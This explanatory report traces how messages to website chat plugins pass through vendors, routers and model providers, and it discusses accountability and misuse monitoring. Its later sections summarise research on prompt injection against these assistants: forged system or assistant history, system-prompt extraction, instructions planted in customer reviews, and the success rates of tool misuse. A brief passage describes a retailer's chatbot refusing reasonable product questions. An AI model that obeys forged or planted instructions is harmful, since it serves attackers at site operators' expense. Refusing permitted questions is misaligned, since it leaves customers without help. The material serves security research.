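# AI assistants embedded in websites: where the data goes and who can oversee its use

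## How a message travels from a website's chat box to an AI company

An embedded assistant is an AI chat or help feature on a website whose owner did not build the model behind it. Shops, universities, charities and local governments use such assistants to answer routine questions. The organisation that runs the site, the site operator, rents the model from a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It often does so through an intermediary, which may be a plugin vendor, a cloud company, or a service that passes requests to several providers. The person who types, the visitor, sees one chat box, usually with the operator's name on it, but the message may pass through the computers of three or four companies before an answer comes back.

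A customer logs in to an imaginary small online skin-care shop, opens the chat box on the page for an eczema cream, and types: "Where is order 4417? My eczema is bad and I need the cream by Friday." The shop needs the order number to answer, but not the diagnosis, which is sent along with it.

### Two designs

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made add-ons that put a chat box on a site without custom programming, and found them on more than 10,000 websites. The study left out larger customer-service platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, so its findings apply better to the skin-care shop than to a bank. The plugins follow two designs. In both, a script in the visitor's browser sends the typed message to a server, but the designs differ in who runs that server and who holds the account with the model provider.

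That account works through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send text to another company's model and get a reply, with no web page or person in between. Each request carries an API key, a long secret string that works like a password and identifies the account to bill. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires the key in the header of every request, the part that comes before the text itself. Anyone who obtains the key can run up charges on the account, so OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells customers to revoke an exposed key promptly.

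In the own-key design, the browser sends the message to the shop's server, which calls the model provider using a key that the shop obtained and pays for. The seven plugins that Kaya and colleagues chose from the catalogue of WordPress, the most widely used software for running websites, work this way. With *AI Engine*, another plugin of this type, the shop gets a key from OpenAI or another provider and pastes it into the plugin's settings. The plugin's developer, MeowApps, says that it stores none of the data itself and that the chat logs, which contain the conversations, are kept in the shop's own WordPress database. The eczema message therefore stays in the shop's database, while a copy goes to the provider. The message may also go to other outside services, since MeowApps lists Pinecone, a search service for website content, among those that can receive data.

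In the vendor design, the browser sends the message to a plugin vendor. The vendor calls the AI company's model under its own account and returns the answer to the browser. The shop pays the vendor a periodic fee and reads the conversations on the vendor's dashboard. All ten general-purpose plugins in the study work this way. The AI company's customer is the vendor, and the company sees the shop's name only if the text it receives includes it.

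A vendor can also know far more about the visitor than the message contains. Chatbase's *Identity Verification* describes how a site sends a logged-in customer's details in a signed token, which must include a user ID and can include an email address, name, phone number and customer number at the payment company Stripe. The chatbot cannot see the token's contents, but it can trigger actions that use them. The chatbot can see anything the shop passes outside the token, and Chatbase's sample code passes the customer's name and age that way. Another vendor, Wonderchat, offers in its *Identity Verification* to attach the verified identity to the chat log and lets the site decide whether the model also receives it. The vendor may therefore hold the phone number of the customer with eczema while the model provider gets only a first name or no name.

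### What the software adds on the way

The visitor typed two sentences. The request that reaches the model is a good deal longer.

The system prompt comes first. It contains instructions that the site operator or intermediary sends with each conversation and that the visitor normally does not see. The skin-care shop might use it to tell the model to act as a friendly sales assistant, name the shop, and refuse questions about anything else.

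The plugin then adds text from the website to the request. Most plugins search a stored copy of the site's text and add the passages that match the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Others add a whole document. Kaya and colleagues also found plugins that copy the page the visitor has open. Such a plugin would send the eczema cream's name and description to the provider even if the visitor had typed only the order number. The programs that collect the site's text mostly take whatever is visible, so the request can also include other customers' reviews.

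The order itself needs a further step, because the model has no access to the shop's records. Many plugins let the model use tools, which are functions that the shop or vendor has connected to the chat. The exchange then runs roughly as follows:

1. The plugin sends the visitor's message together with a description of an order-lookup function.
2. The model replies with an instruction to run that function.
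3. The plugin runs it against the shop's order system. In an example from the vendor SiteSpeak, the web address of the order system has a slot for the customer's account number, and the software fills the slot from the visitor's login.
4. The plugin sends the result to the model, along with everything that came before.
5. The model writes the answer that the visitor reads.

One question has now produced two requests to the provider. How much order data the provider receives depends on how the shop wrote the function. It might return only "shipped Tuesday", or it might return the whole order record, which may include a name, a home address and everything else in the parcel. If the visitor also uploads a picture of the rash, AI Engine stores it on the shop's server and then, according to MeowApps, sends OpenAI either the image itself or a public web address for it.

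### Why the eczema goes out again with the next question

Suppose the visitor now asks, "Can you send it to my office instead?" The model cannot interpret "it" without the earlier messages, which it does not retain by default. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, so the customer's software must send the full conversation with each request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each text request as independent unless the customer chooses otherwise.

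Anthropic's sample code shows this growth in tokens, the words or fragments of words that providers use to count text. A request containing only "Hello, Claude" has 12 input tokens. The follow-up, which repeats the greeting and the reply and then asks a short new question, has 30.

If the software sends the whole conversation each time, request number *k* carries *k* messages from the visitor and *k* − 1 earlier answers, or 2*k* − 1 messages in all. A conversation of *n* questions then sends 1 + 3 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*² messages to the provider, counting repeats. With five questions the total is 25, and all five requests include the eczema, which the visitor mentioned only once, in the first question. The total is higher if the assistant looks up orders and lower if the plugin forwards only part of the history.

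The conversation has to be stored somewhere between requests, and Kaya and colleagues found three common arrangements among the 14 plugins that use ordinary web requests. Some keep the history on the shop's or vendor's server. Eight keep it in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of it back with each new message. Others leave it with the model provider. OpenAI can store a conversation under an identifier so that the customer's software sends only what is new, and Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, called message threads. With these features, the earlier messages stay with the provider between questions. The model still has to process them, and OpenAI still bills for them when the customer links each request to the previous response.

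### Cloud resellers and request routers

Either design can also include a cloud reseller, such as Amazon or Microsoft, that offers other developers' models through its own service. The shop or vendor then uses an account with the reseller instead of one with the developer.

In some of these arrangements, the text never reaches the company that made the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a model service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Amazon copies each model developer's software into accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to prompts, replies or Bedrock's logs. Microsoft likewise says that prompts and replies are not available to OpenAI when Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself.

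Other services sold under the same cloud brands do send messages to the developer. In *Clarification Need*, a question on Microsoft's help forum, Meyer (2026) cites Microsoft's documentation that Claude models in its Foundry service run on infrastructure managed by Anthropic. Anthropic also sells access through Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service from Bedrock, where Anthropic handles any retained data itself. The rules can also change quickly. In June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers could use two new Claude models on Bedrock only if they let Amazon send prompts and replies to Anthropic for human review. AWS's *Data retention* now labels that setting a legacy one and states that Bedrock does not share content with model providers; if a developer requires human review, Amazon's staff carry it out.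 A shop that says it uses Claude "through Amazon" has therefore not told its visitors who receives their messages, because that depends on the service and the date.

A request router, such as OpenRouter or Vercel's AI Gateway, accepts requests in one format and forwards each to one of many models. The full text passes through the router even if the router stores none of it. OpenRouter says it does not store prompts or replies by default, with exceptions for safety and legal duties. It says it does store metadata, which is information about a request other than its content, such as the number of tokens and how long the answer took. For the question about order 4417, the metadata would include the request's length and time but nothing about eczema.

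Routers also affect how the provider tells visitors apart. A shop or vendor can add an end-user identifier, a code that stands for one visitor without naming that person. OpenAI recommends such codes but does not require them. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the gateway forwards the code to whichever company serves the model, including a cloud reseller. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, OpenRouter mixes the code into its own scrambled identity and passes that on instead. If the customer sends no code, all of that customer's requests share one identity. The shop can also be harder to identify, because since October 2026 the AI Engine plugin has by default labelled the requests it sends to OpenRouter with its own name instead of each site's.

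### Who receives what

Every internet connection also discloses a network address (IP address), which often reveals the visitor's rough location. When a server stands between the browser and the provider, the provider sees the server's address, and receives the visitor's only if the software copies it into the request. Voice chat can be an exception, because OpenAI issues short-lived secrets that let a browser connect to it directly. In a 2025 thread on a forum for the discussion software Discourse, *What User Information is Exposed to LLMs in Discourse AI*, the developer of two AI plugins said that they send usernames and the text of posts but no IP addresses or user profiles. Other plugins may send more.

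The table follows the message about order 4417. "Full request" means the message with the system prompt, website text, order data and earlier turns.

| Party | Words | Network address | Page | Account name | Visitor's identity | What it does with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, own-key design | Message, and history if the browser keeps it | Visitor's | Yes, in most set-ups | Customer's login at the shop | Known after login | Can log it; sends it to the browser |
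| Shop, vendor design | Conversation on the vendor's dashboard; order lookups | Vendor's, for order lookups | Already known from the visit to the site | Customer's login at the shop | Known after login | Can read it on the dashboard |
| Plugin vendor | Message; builds the full request | Visitor's | If the chat script or shop passes it | Shop's account with the vendor | Whatever the shop passes | Can log it; sends it to the browser |
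| Request router, if used | Full request | Calling server's | Only if in the text | Shop's or vendor's account with the router | Optional code, plus anything in the text | Passes it back; may keep metadata |
| Cloud reseller hosting the model, if used | Full request | Calling server's or router's | Only if in the text | Shop's, vendor's or router's cloud account | Optional code, plus anything in the text | Generates and returns it |
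| Model provider, if it serves the model | Full request | Calling server's or router's | Only if in the text | Shop's in the own-key design; vendor's in the vendor design; possibly a router's | Optional code, plus anything in the text | Generates it; returns it with token counts |
| Third-party tracker in the page | Only what its script can read | Visitor's | Yes | Shop's account with the tracking company | Cookie, or an email address typed into a form | May read it if it appears in the page |

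How long the companies keep what they receive varies with the service and its settings.

### The browser's own flow to trackers

The tracker in the last row is not used to answer the question. For the assistant to work, the message must go from the browser to a server and from there to other companies' servers. Shops also put third-party trackers in their pages. These are pieces of advertising or analytics code from companies such as Google, Meta or TikTok, and they separately send reports straight from the visitor's browser to the tracking company.

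*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) explains how such code can collect information from a conversation. A tracker's script runs inside the page and can read its text, address and title. When a person fills in a registration form, the script can take their email address. If the person later asks the chatbot a question, the site gives the conversation a title that summarises it, and the next click prompts the script to read the page again. The tracking company can then connect the email address with the subject of the question. This can happen even if nobody designed the script to read chats, because it collects titles on every page where it runs.

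Bekos and colleagues tested 42 dedicated chatbot sites, including ChatGPT and its competitors, and found that 21 passed conversation titles to trackers and nine passed on users' prompts word for word. They did not test shop assistants, and the mechanism only partly applies to them. A shop's chat box seldom gives each conversation its own page title. Some plugins also load the chat inside a frame, a page within the page, and if the frame comes from the vendor's domain, the browser normally stops the shop's other scripts from reading it. But a tracker may collect revealing information without access to the chat, such as a page title containing "eczema cream" and perhaps an email address the visitor typed into the checkout form.

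To decide which data recipients count as outsiders, Jazlan and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, compare each recipient's domain name and owner with the chatbot's. A first party shares the chatbot's registered domain name, a platform party has a different name but the same owner, and a third party differs in both. The researchers note that the domain name alone can be misleading because a site can route analytics data through its own domain.

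The two flows also differ in how much a visitor can see. Anyone can record what their own browser sends and see data going to a tracker. The same recording shows the message going to the shop or the vendor, but not where it goes next, because the next connection runs between servers. Kaya and colleagues could follow that connection for the WordPress plugins because they had supplied the API key themselves and could open OpenAI's record of the requests. They had such access for only one of the general-purpose plugins. For the others, they had to work out how the vendor assembled its requests by questioning the chatbot.

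## Theories of why each company sees only part of the chain

The companies in the chain can lose track of a message too, because each knows its own suppliers and customers but often little about anyone further along. Much of the writing on this draws on an argument about rented AI services in general from *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023).

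### The accountability horizon

In this account, an algorithmic supply chain consists of several organisations that each contribute to producing, deploying or using an AI system and pass data to one another. The accountability horizon is the point in the chain beyond which an organisation cannot see. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, which is one step along the chain, and may know whom those partners deal with, which is a second. It may know nothing about the data flows beyond that. The distance to the horizon varies with the organisation and the chain.

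Accountability here means that a company explains its conduct to a regulator, a court or another body that can impose consequences. This fails if nobody can work out which company should explain. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum pointed out that blame for computer systems is hard to assign because groups usually build them. Scholars call this the "many hands" problem. Renting a model makes the problem worse, because the company that runs it keeps control and can change or withdraw it while customers are using it.

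A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how the model was built and how it is used, so even a full list of the companies involved would not be enough. The model provider knows how it built the model but not the many ways customers use it, while the customer knows its own use but little about the model. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no organisation knows enough about both to assess the risks reliably.

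### Three companies and one visitor

The skin-care shop is a simple test of the theory. In the vendor design, the plugin vendor deals directly with both the shop and the model provider, so it knows the whole chain. The shop and the provider are two steps apart, so under the theory they may or may not know about each other. The shop learns who the provider is if the vendor names its suppliers or lets the shop choose a model. The provider learns of the shop if the system prompt mentions it.

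The visitor's position is less clear. The customer with eczema is three steps from the provider by contract, because the customer buys from the shop, the shop pays the vendor, and the vendor pays the provider. The distance is two steps by data flow, because the browser sends the message straight to the vendor, which sends it to the provider. The theory leaves open which count matters. With a request router and a cloud reseller in the chain, both counts exceed two.

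The example also shows that the model provider can receive the whole message without knowing who the customer or the shop is. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, argues that each organisation can see only the instructions it added. This claim fits the shop, which does not normally see what the vendor adds. It fits the model provider less well, because the provider's servers receive the finished request, although the request may not show which company wrote which instruction.

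The shop could ask the provider, but it depends on the provider far more than the provider depends on any one shop, and small customers usually have to accept a standard contract or go without the service. If the customer with eczema asks the shop who received the message, that answer may also be vague. As Cobbe and colleagues note, the EU's highest court has accepted that a company that doesn't know the recipients' identities can name categories of recipient instead.

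### Secrecy, ignorance and combination

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may never reach the business that uses an AI system. A supplier may withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' components work together. A disclosure rule could deal with secrecy, but it could not make a supplier disclose something it does not know.

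In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh use an imagined workplace support chatbot to show how problems can arise when components are combined. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response to the crisis. A passing complaint ends as a formal report, even though every component may have worked as intended. Neumann and Singh argue that typically no organisation can observe all the components. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would not solve this, because the software around the model can stay closed. AI agents would make the components even harder to observe, because they can choose tools and services while they work. A list of suppliers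 drawn up in advance may therefore be wrong by the time a visitor asks a question.

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe people who have suffered harm going from one support desk to the next while each company plausibly blames another. The researchers find that reliance on proprietary services can stop anyone from tracing a fault beyond a single company, and that there is no standard method for auditing a whole chain.

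There is little data on how common this is. In Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study, 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The study's survey had 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so 78% probably means 14 people. Respondents worked in fields such as finance, technology and defence, where organisations probably pay more attention to their suppliers than a small shop would.

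Outside researchers see little more of the chain than the companies do. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers, ran automated searches, and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. The data leave out private deals and are densest around the large providers. They probably also miss small purchases, such as a skin-care shop's subscription to a chat plugin, because these are unlikely to be announced publicly.

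### Looking for misuse in the traffic

A provider that cannot see its customers' websites might still infer something from the requests they send. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early form of what providers now call abuse monitoring, which checks API traffic for forbidden uses. Providers charge by the request, so they already record some information about each one. The proposed system would collect these records, add inputs and outputs where necessary, and compare them with "misuse indicators", patterns that justify a closer look but do not prove wrongdoing.

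The worked example is face recognition, with five indicators:

- a high rate of requests to detect faces, which may point to surveillance of a population;
- many faces in a single image or video, which may mean that someone is analysing crowds;
- many different faces over time, another possible sign of surveillance;
- repeated attempts to identify the same person, which may mean that someone is tracking them;
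- objects on a blacklist, such as placards, which may mean that someone is screening protests.

The provider would look for anomalies to catch dangers that nobody foresaw. It would compare each customer's current behaviour with its past behaviour and with that of other customers, much as security software detects unusual network traffic.

Javadi, Norval and colleagues followed up in 2021 with *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, which classified such indicators by what they require and how they might fail. An indicator may need the content of requests or only metadata, examine one customer or compare many, and require temporary or permanent records. Customers may also find ways around it. The researchers showed that grouping similar face data is a promising way to estimate how many different people's faces a service has processed, and that grouping customers by their usage can reveal outliers.

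The comparison works best when one account belongs to one organisation with one purpose, so it is harder to apply to embedded assistants. Suppose a plugin vendor serves 1,000 shops that each send 200 messages a day, and someone writes a script that uses the skin-care shop's chat box as a free AI service, adding 400 messages a day. If the shop has its own key, its traffic triples from 200 to 600. If the shops share the vendor's account, the total rises from 200,000 to 200,400, or 0.2%, which no sensible alarm would catch. The provider could separate the traffic using end-user identifiers or a code for each site, but only if the vendor sends them.

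Reading the messages would help identify misuse up to a point. The forum post *distinguishing misuse is difficult and uncomfortable* gives the example of code that checks a firewall for mistakes. The code is the same whether or not the firewall belongs to the person asking. More context would show whose firewall it is, and one way to get that context is to snoop on the user.

### The provider as a monitor of other firms' visitors

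The 2020 proposal itself includes the legal objection to such monitoring. EU data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. AI companies generally present themselves as processors for their customers. A provider that monitors traffic for its own reasons decides why and how to use the data, so Javadi and colleagues think it would probably become a controller for that monitoring and take on much heavier duties.

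Health information gets extra protection, and in their analysis the provider would probably need the person's explicit consent. But it cannot ask people for consent until it knows who they are and what their messages contain. In the eczema case, the provider would have to read the message to learn that it contained health information and that reading it required consent.

Liability law could also discourage AI providers from monitoring how their services are used. In 2020, EU law protected companies that passively stored other people's illegal content, as long as they did not know about it. The researchers were unsure whether AI services qualified, but a provider that did would have had a reason to "play dumb", since looking for misuse could create a duty to act on it. They suggested that a statute requiring monitoring, with safeguards, could supply the legal basis that consent cannot.

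The objection applies most strongly to reading content. Counting requests per account reveals very little about any visitor, but it also fails to detect the script that uses the vendor's account.

### Who should do the watching

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, asked the public who should be accountable for AI systems and received good arguments for both developers and the businesses that deploy their models, according to its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024).

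Model providers know their models best and serve many customers, so they may notice a scheme that spreads a few requests across hundreds of sites. They can also cut off access. In *Protecting society from AI misuse*, Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) argue that some dangerous capabilities justify controls over who can use a model and for what, and such controls are easiest to apply where the model runs. But providers lack context. Hopkins and colleagues describe a retailer whose chatbot refuses reasonable questions about cleaners, BB guns or sex toys because the model's safety rules treat the subjects as unacceptable. A monitor with the same rules would wrongly flag the same customers.

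The site operator has that context and can see that a long question about Python programming is out of place in a skin-care shop. One group that responded to the US agency wanted regulators to concentrate on operators, because operators make the most important decisions about how an algorithm affects people. But Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that small businesses may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. Their incentive to watch for misuse also depends on how the assistant is set up. A shop that uses its own API key pays for every answer a stranger's script extracts, while one that pays a vendor a flat fee may lose nothing and so has little reason to read the logs.

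Intermediaries get less attention in this debate than they deserve. The plugin vendor knows which shop each message came from and can compare that shop with 999 others, so it can easily spot the jump from 200 to 600 messages. It also pays the model bill. Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible. The vendor's knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm make it a strong candidate for spotting misused sites. However, a vendor may be as small as its customers, and a careless or dishonest one would be checking its own work. A request router is a weaker candidate because it handles the traffic but may have no information about the websites.

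A regulator sees none of this traffic and depends on what companies report. The legal think tank LawAI points to US precedents in the Bank Secrecy Act and the laws against child sexual abuse material, which require private companies to record or report suspicious activity. It takes seriously the objection that people may reasonably expect to use AI tools without government surveillance, and that the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment typically protects such expectations. Brown focuses more on the flow of information. Regulators would require suppliers to pass facts down the chain and would give customers a way to report problems back up.

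The law could also leave open who does the monitoring. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the many-hands problem has already led to arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault. That company would then have a reason to do the monitoring itself or pay someone better placed to do it.

### Checking who the customer is

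Banks must verify their customers' identities, a practice called "know your customer". In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues found that AI services typically made few or no such checks, and suggested that checks at sign-up could help providers learn what customers intend to do. A check also makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes requiring something like a passport for access to a separate model with advanced knowledge of biology, partly to stop one person from opening several accounts.

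Identity checks are harder to justify for ordinary chat models. Providers sell access through automatic sign-up, and the checks would slow that down and put off some small customers. Providers would also hold identity documents that thieves would want.

The identity check also covers only the account holder. If a plugin vendor serves 1,000 shops, verifying the vendor doesn't identify the shops or their visitors, and Cobbe and colleagues concede that such measures reveal only one or two steps of the chain. The provider could require vendors to check their own customers, at further cost. If the checks extended to visitors, people would have to show identification, such as a passport, even to ask about a parcel. Identity checks therefore make most sense for the few models that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

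### Predictions that evidence can test

Theory shows what is possible, not how often it happens. These arguments establish that a provider can fail to notice a misused shop, but they do not say how many shops are misused or how many providers fail to notice. They do lead to predictions that documents, tests and incident reports could contradict:

- **Providers will know accounts but not deployments.** Their records will follow keys and accounts, and they will be unable to list the websites behind a vendor's account. A provider that made vendors register every site would be a counterexample.
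- **Many site operators will be unable to say whose model answers their visitors.** Their privacy notices will stop at the vendor's name or mention only a category, such as "AI service providers".
- **Misuse will come to light sooner on a shop's own key than on a vendor's shared account.** The first sign will often be an unexpected bill.
- **Providers will act against whole accounts.** Where a vendor sends no end-user identifiers, one abusive visitor could cost every shop on that account its assistant.
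- **Contracts will push the duty to watch down the chain.** If providers fear the liability that comes with knowledge, their terms will make customers responsible for what visitors do, including customers who have no practical means of checking.

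## Surveys and tests of chatbot plugins on public websites

Kaya and colleagues studied 17 plugins and described the own-key and vendor designs. They also counted the websites that run these plugins and tested whether the plugins keep a visitor's words separate from the site operator's instructions. The count shows how many sites can share one vendor's account, and the tests show how far a provider can trust instructions sent in an operator's name.

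### Counting the sites

To find own-key plugins, the researchers searched the WordPress plugin marketplace for ChatGPT chatbots and got 116 results. They kept seven after discarding plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, used no language model or used one only to write content, would not run reliably on a test site, or did not let owners customise them with the site's own data. To find vendor plugins, they used search engines and blog posts that compare products, and chose ten. They left out three more, used on about 300 sites in total, because these had no free tier or short subscription to test with.

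Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in the code of pages that use it. The researchers looked for these markers in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The August 2024 snapshot covers 38.3 million registered domains, and 10,417 of them had a marker, about one in 3,700. By April 2025 the number had risen to 17,474. Sites with vendor plugins increased from 6,883 to 12,208, and sites with WordPress plugins from 3,534 to 5,266.

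The number of sites using these plugins rose 68% in the eight months from August to April, but the August count has no figure for two plugins that were on a combined 1,182 sites in April. Without those two, the rise is 56%. One vendor's plugin was on about 7,600 of the April sites, or 43%, so a single company may stand between a model provider and thousands of site operators.

Most of the sites were small, though 7.5% of the August group ranked among the million most popular domains. The sites included those of international airports and used 93 languages.

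A site can have a marker without having a working assistant. In September 2024 the researchers visited 200 randomly chosen sites from the list. Of these, 195 were online, 180 still had the marker, 162 showed a chat box, and 125 had an assistant that answered. At that rate, about 6,500 sites on the whole August list would have had working assistants.

Thirty of the 37 visible but silent assistants were own-key plugins. In 13 cases the site's OpenAI account had run out of quota, in two the chosen model no longer existed, and in two nobody had selected a model. The other seven were vendor plugins, which failed for reasons such as exceeding the site's plan. Overall, 92% of the visible vendor assistants worked, compared with 57% of the own-key ones. The study does not distinguish between accounts that strangers had used up and accounts the owner had stopped paying for. An operator who leaves a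 broken chat box on the site is probably not reading its logs for signs of misuse.

### The assistants outside the count

The figure of 17,474 is a minimum. It excludes the larger customer-service platforms, such as Intercom and Tidio, which the researchers considered less prone to the weaknesses they were studying. Their method also misses assistants that companies built for themselves and those that leave no distinctive marker in the page, as is often the case on sites made with the website builder Wix.

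The excluded platforms appear on many more popular sites. *An Empirical Assessment of Security and Privacy Risks of Web based-Chatbots* (2022) searched the million most popular websites for five chat products and found them on 13,515, with Intercom and LiveChat the most common. Two years later, Kaya and colleagues found the 17 plugins they studied on only 783 sites in a similar list. But the older survey predates ChatGPT, so it measures the market for website chat, not the use of language models.

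Commercial trackers have newer figures with the same problem. WMTips' *AI Chatbot Software for Websites* ranks Tidio and Intercom first and second in 2026, while Chatbase, which builds on other companies' models, comes ninth. Aguko's *Global Live Chat Usage Statistics and Market Share* counted 889,883 sites with live-chat tools in February 2026, without separating AI from human staff. The trackers' figures also differ widely. Aguko gives the product LiveChat a 6% share, which would be about 53,000 sites. Similarweb's *LiveChat 市场份额和使用统计数据*, a Chinese-language market-share page, put the same product on 446,801 sites that month.

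Two established surveys of web technology offer little help in counting embedded assistants. W3Techs, which publishes statistics on the software behind websites, had no category for chat widgets in May 2026, when Spivak requested one on its forum in *Proposal* (2026) and the administrator agreed to discuss it. HTTP Archive's *Generative AI*, a chapter of its 2025 review of the web, covers models that run inside the browser and AI-written content. Studies of trackers, such as *Tracking Conversations* and the one by Bekos and colleagues, examined chatbots on their makers' own sites. Kaya and colleagues' April 2025 count of "more than 10,000 websites" is the firmest available for plugins built on language models, and *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a paper on manipulative shop assistants, still cited it in November 2026. The total for all embedded assistants is certainly higher, by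 an unknown amount.

### A history that the visitor can rewrite

A request to a model is a list of messages, each labelled with a role that shows where it came from. The system role marks instructions from whoever built the application, the user role marks what the visitor typed, the assistant role marks the model's earlier answers, and the tool role marks results from functions such as an order lookup. Providers train their models to give system messages the most authority and to trust visitors' messages and tool results less. This ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, is a main defence against prompt injection, in which someone tries to change a model's behaviour by inserting instructions into the text it reads.

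The ranking works only if the labels are accurate. Eight plugins, used on about 8,000 sites in August 2024, kept the conversation history in the visitor's browser, and none checked whether the history sent back matched the actual conversation. A visitor with some technical skill could therefore change the record of the assistant's earlier replies. With seven of the eight, the visitor could also add messages under the system role, which the model would treat as further instructions from the site.

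At the skin-care shop, such a visitor could make it appear that the shop had told its assistant to help with programming. The shop would have trouble finding out, because the plugins' dashboards showed the original greeting even when the visitor had replaced it, and left out all system messages, real or forged. For three of the eight plugins, the altered messages did appear in the model provider's record of requests, which the holder of the API key can open.

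The researchers tested for the weakness on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, working only within their own chat sessions. They tried to get each assistant to disclose its system prompt. Asking for it worked on 1% of sites. Sending a forged message worked on 56% of sites under the system role and 55% under the assistant role. At least one attempt succeeded on 219 sites, or 73%.

Most operators wrote little of the collected prompts themselves. About 31% of the prompts were exact copies of the vendor's templates, and 76% contained more than four-fifths of a template. Nearly all included an instruction to decline questions outside the assistant's subject. Around 5% included an instruction to collect visitors' names or contact details, which then reach both the vendor and the model provider. The researchers doubt that operators foresee this.

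### Strangers' text in the site's own material

Fifteen of the plugins can load a site's pages automatically, and none of the fifteen separates the owner's product description from customer reviews on the same page. A reviewer could therefore plant instructions that the assistant reads while helping someone else. The planted text remains until somebody removes it, whereas a forged chat history affects only the forger's own conversation.

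To see how often strangers' text already reaches assistants, the researchers picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of them, and 36 displayed these on product pages. Without planting any text, the researchers asked the assistants at those 36 shops about particular reviews, and 13 gave details that could only have come from the reviews. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. The method also undercounts, because some assistants refused to discuss customers and the researchers asked each one at most five questions. The result shows that the assistants were exposed to strangers' text, but does not show that anyone had exploited this.

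A plugin could limit the danger by passing such text to the model under the tool role, the least trusted role. Only one of the 15 plugins did so, by using OpenAI's own search tool. Seven used the system role, four the assistant role and three the user role. The seven that used the system role were on about three-quarters of the sites in the April 2025 count, though not every site with such a plugin loads its own pages. The role is less certain for most vendor plugins because the researchers had to infer it from the assistant's answers. Thirteen of the 15 plugins kept no record in their dashboards of which passages the model had received.

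### What the laboratory tests measured

Kaya and colleagues then built a simulated shop assistant from 35 product pages of a company that sells water bottles. They ran it on 11 models, five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google, and tried three kinds of misuse. They tried to extract the system prompt and to get the assistant to write a short program, which represented any unauthorised task done at the shop's expense. They also tried to make it misuse a tool by posting a stranger's link to a company-wide message channel.

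The tests varied the role under which the attacker's message arrived and the strictness of the system prompt. The loose prompt told the assistant to be a helpful sales agent. The strict prompt also forbade tasks outside that job, and the most specific prompt explicitly forbade programming. Each combination was repeated ten times per model. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded.

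| Misuse | System prompt | Forged as system | Forged as assistant | Sent as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the system prompt | Loose | 54% | 41% | 28% |
| | Strict | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| | Strict, programming named | 60% | 42% | 1% |
| Unauthorised programming | Loose | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| | Strict | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| | Strict, programming named | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Misusing a tool | Loose | 30% | 48% | 37% |
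| | Strict | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| | Strict, programming named | 60% | 71% | 37% |

The system column covers only OpenAI's models, because Anthropic's and Google's accepted a single system message and the software could not add another. The paper summarises the programming results as 25–100% success when a plugin fails to keep roles apart and 0–25% when it keeps them apart. The averages in its detailed results are somewhat lower at both ends. For unauthorised programming through ordinary messages under the loose prompt, the detailed average is 10%, while the paper's text gives about 20%. Both sets of figures show a large difference between forged and honest labels.

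Stricter prompts help most against unauthorised tasks. In these tests, one sentence telling the assistant to stay in role reduced unauthorised programming to zero when visitors could write only as themselves. It did not protect the tool, and misuse through forged messages became more common. Instructions for using a tool are separate from instructions about the assistant's job, so tightening one does not change the other.

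The choice of model mattered more for tools. With ordinary user messages and a loose prompt, attempts at misuse succeeded 2% of the time on OpenAI's models, 33% on Anthropic's and 100% on Google's. All the Anthropic successes came from its smallest model. Correct labels therefore did not protect a shop that had connected a tool to one of the Google models.

This risk was growing during the study. The most popular plugin added support for tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers found 144 assistants that used them. Some tools searched the web or offered appointments, but 42 assistants had tools that the site had built itself, for tasks such as tracking orders.

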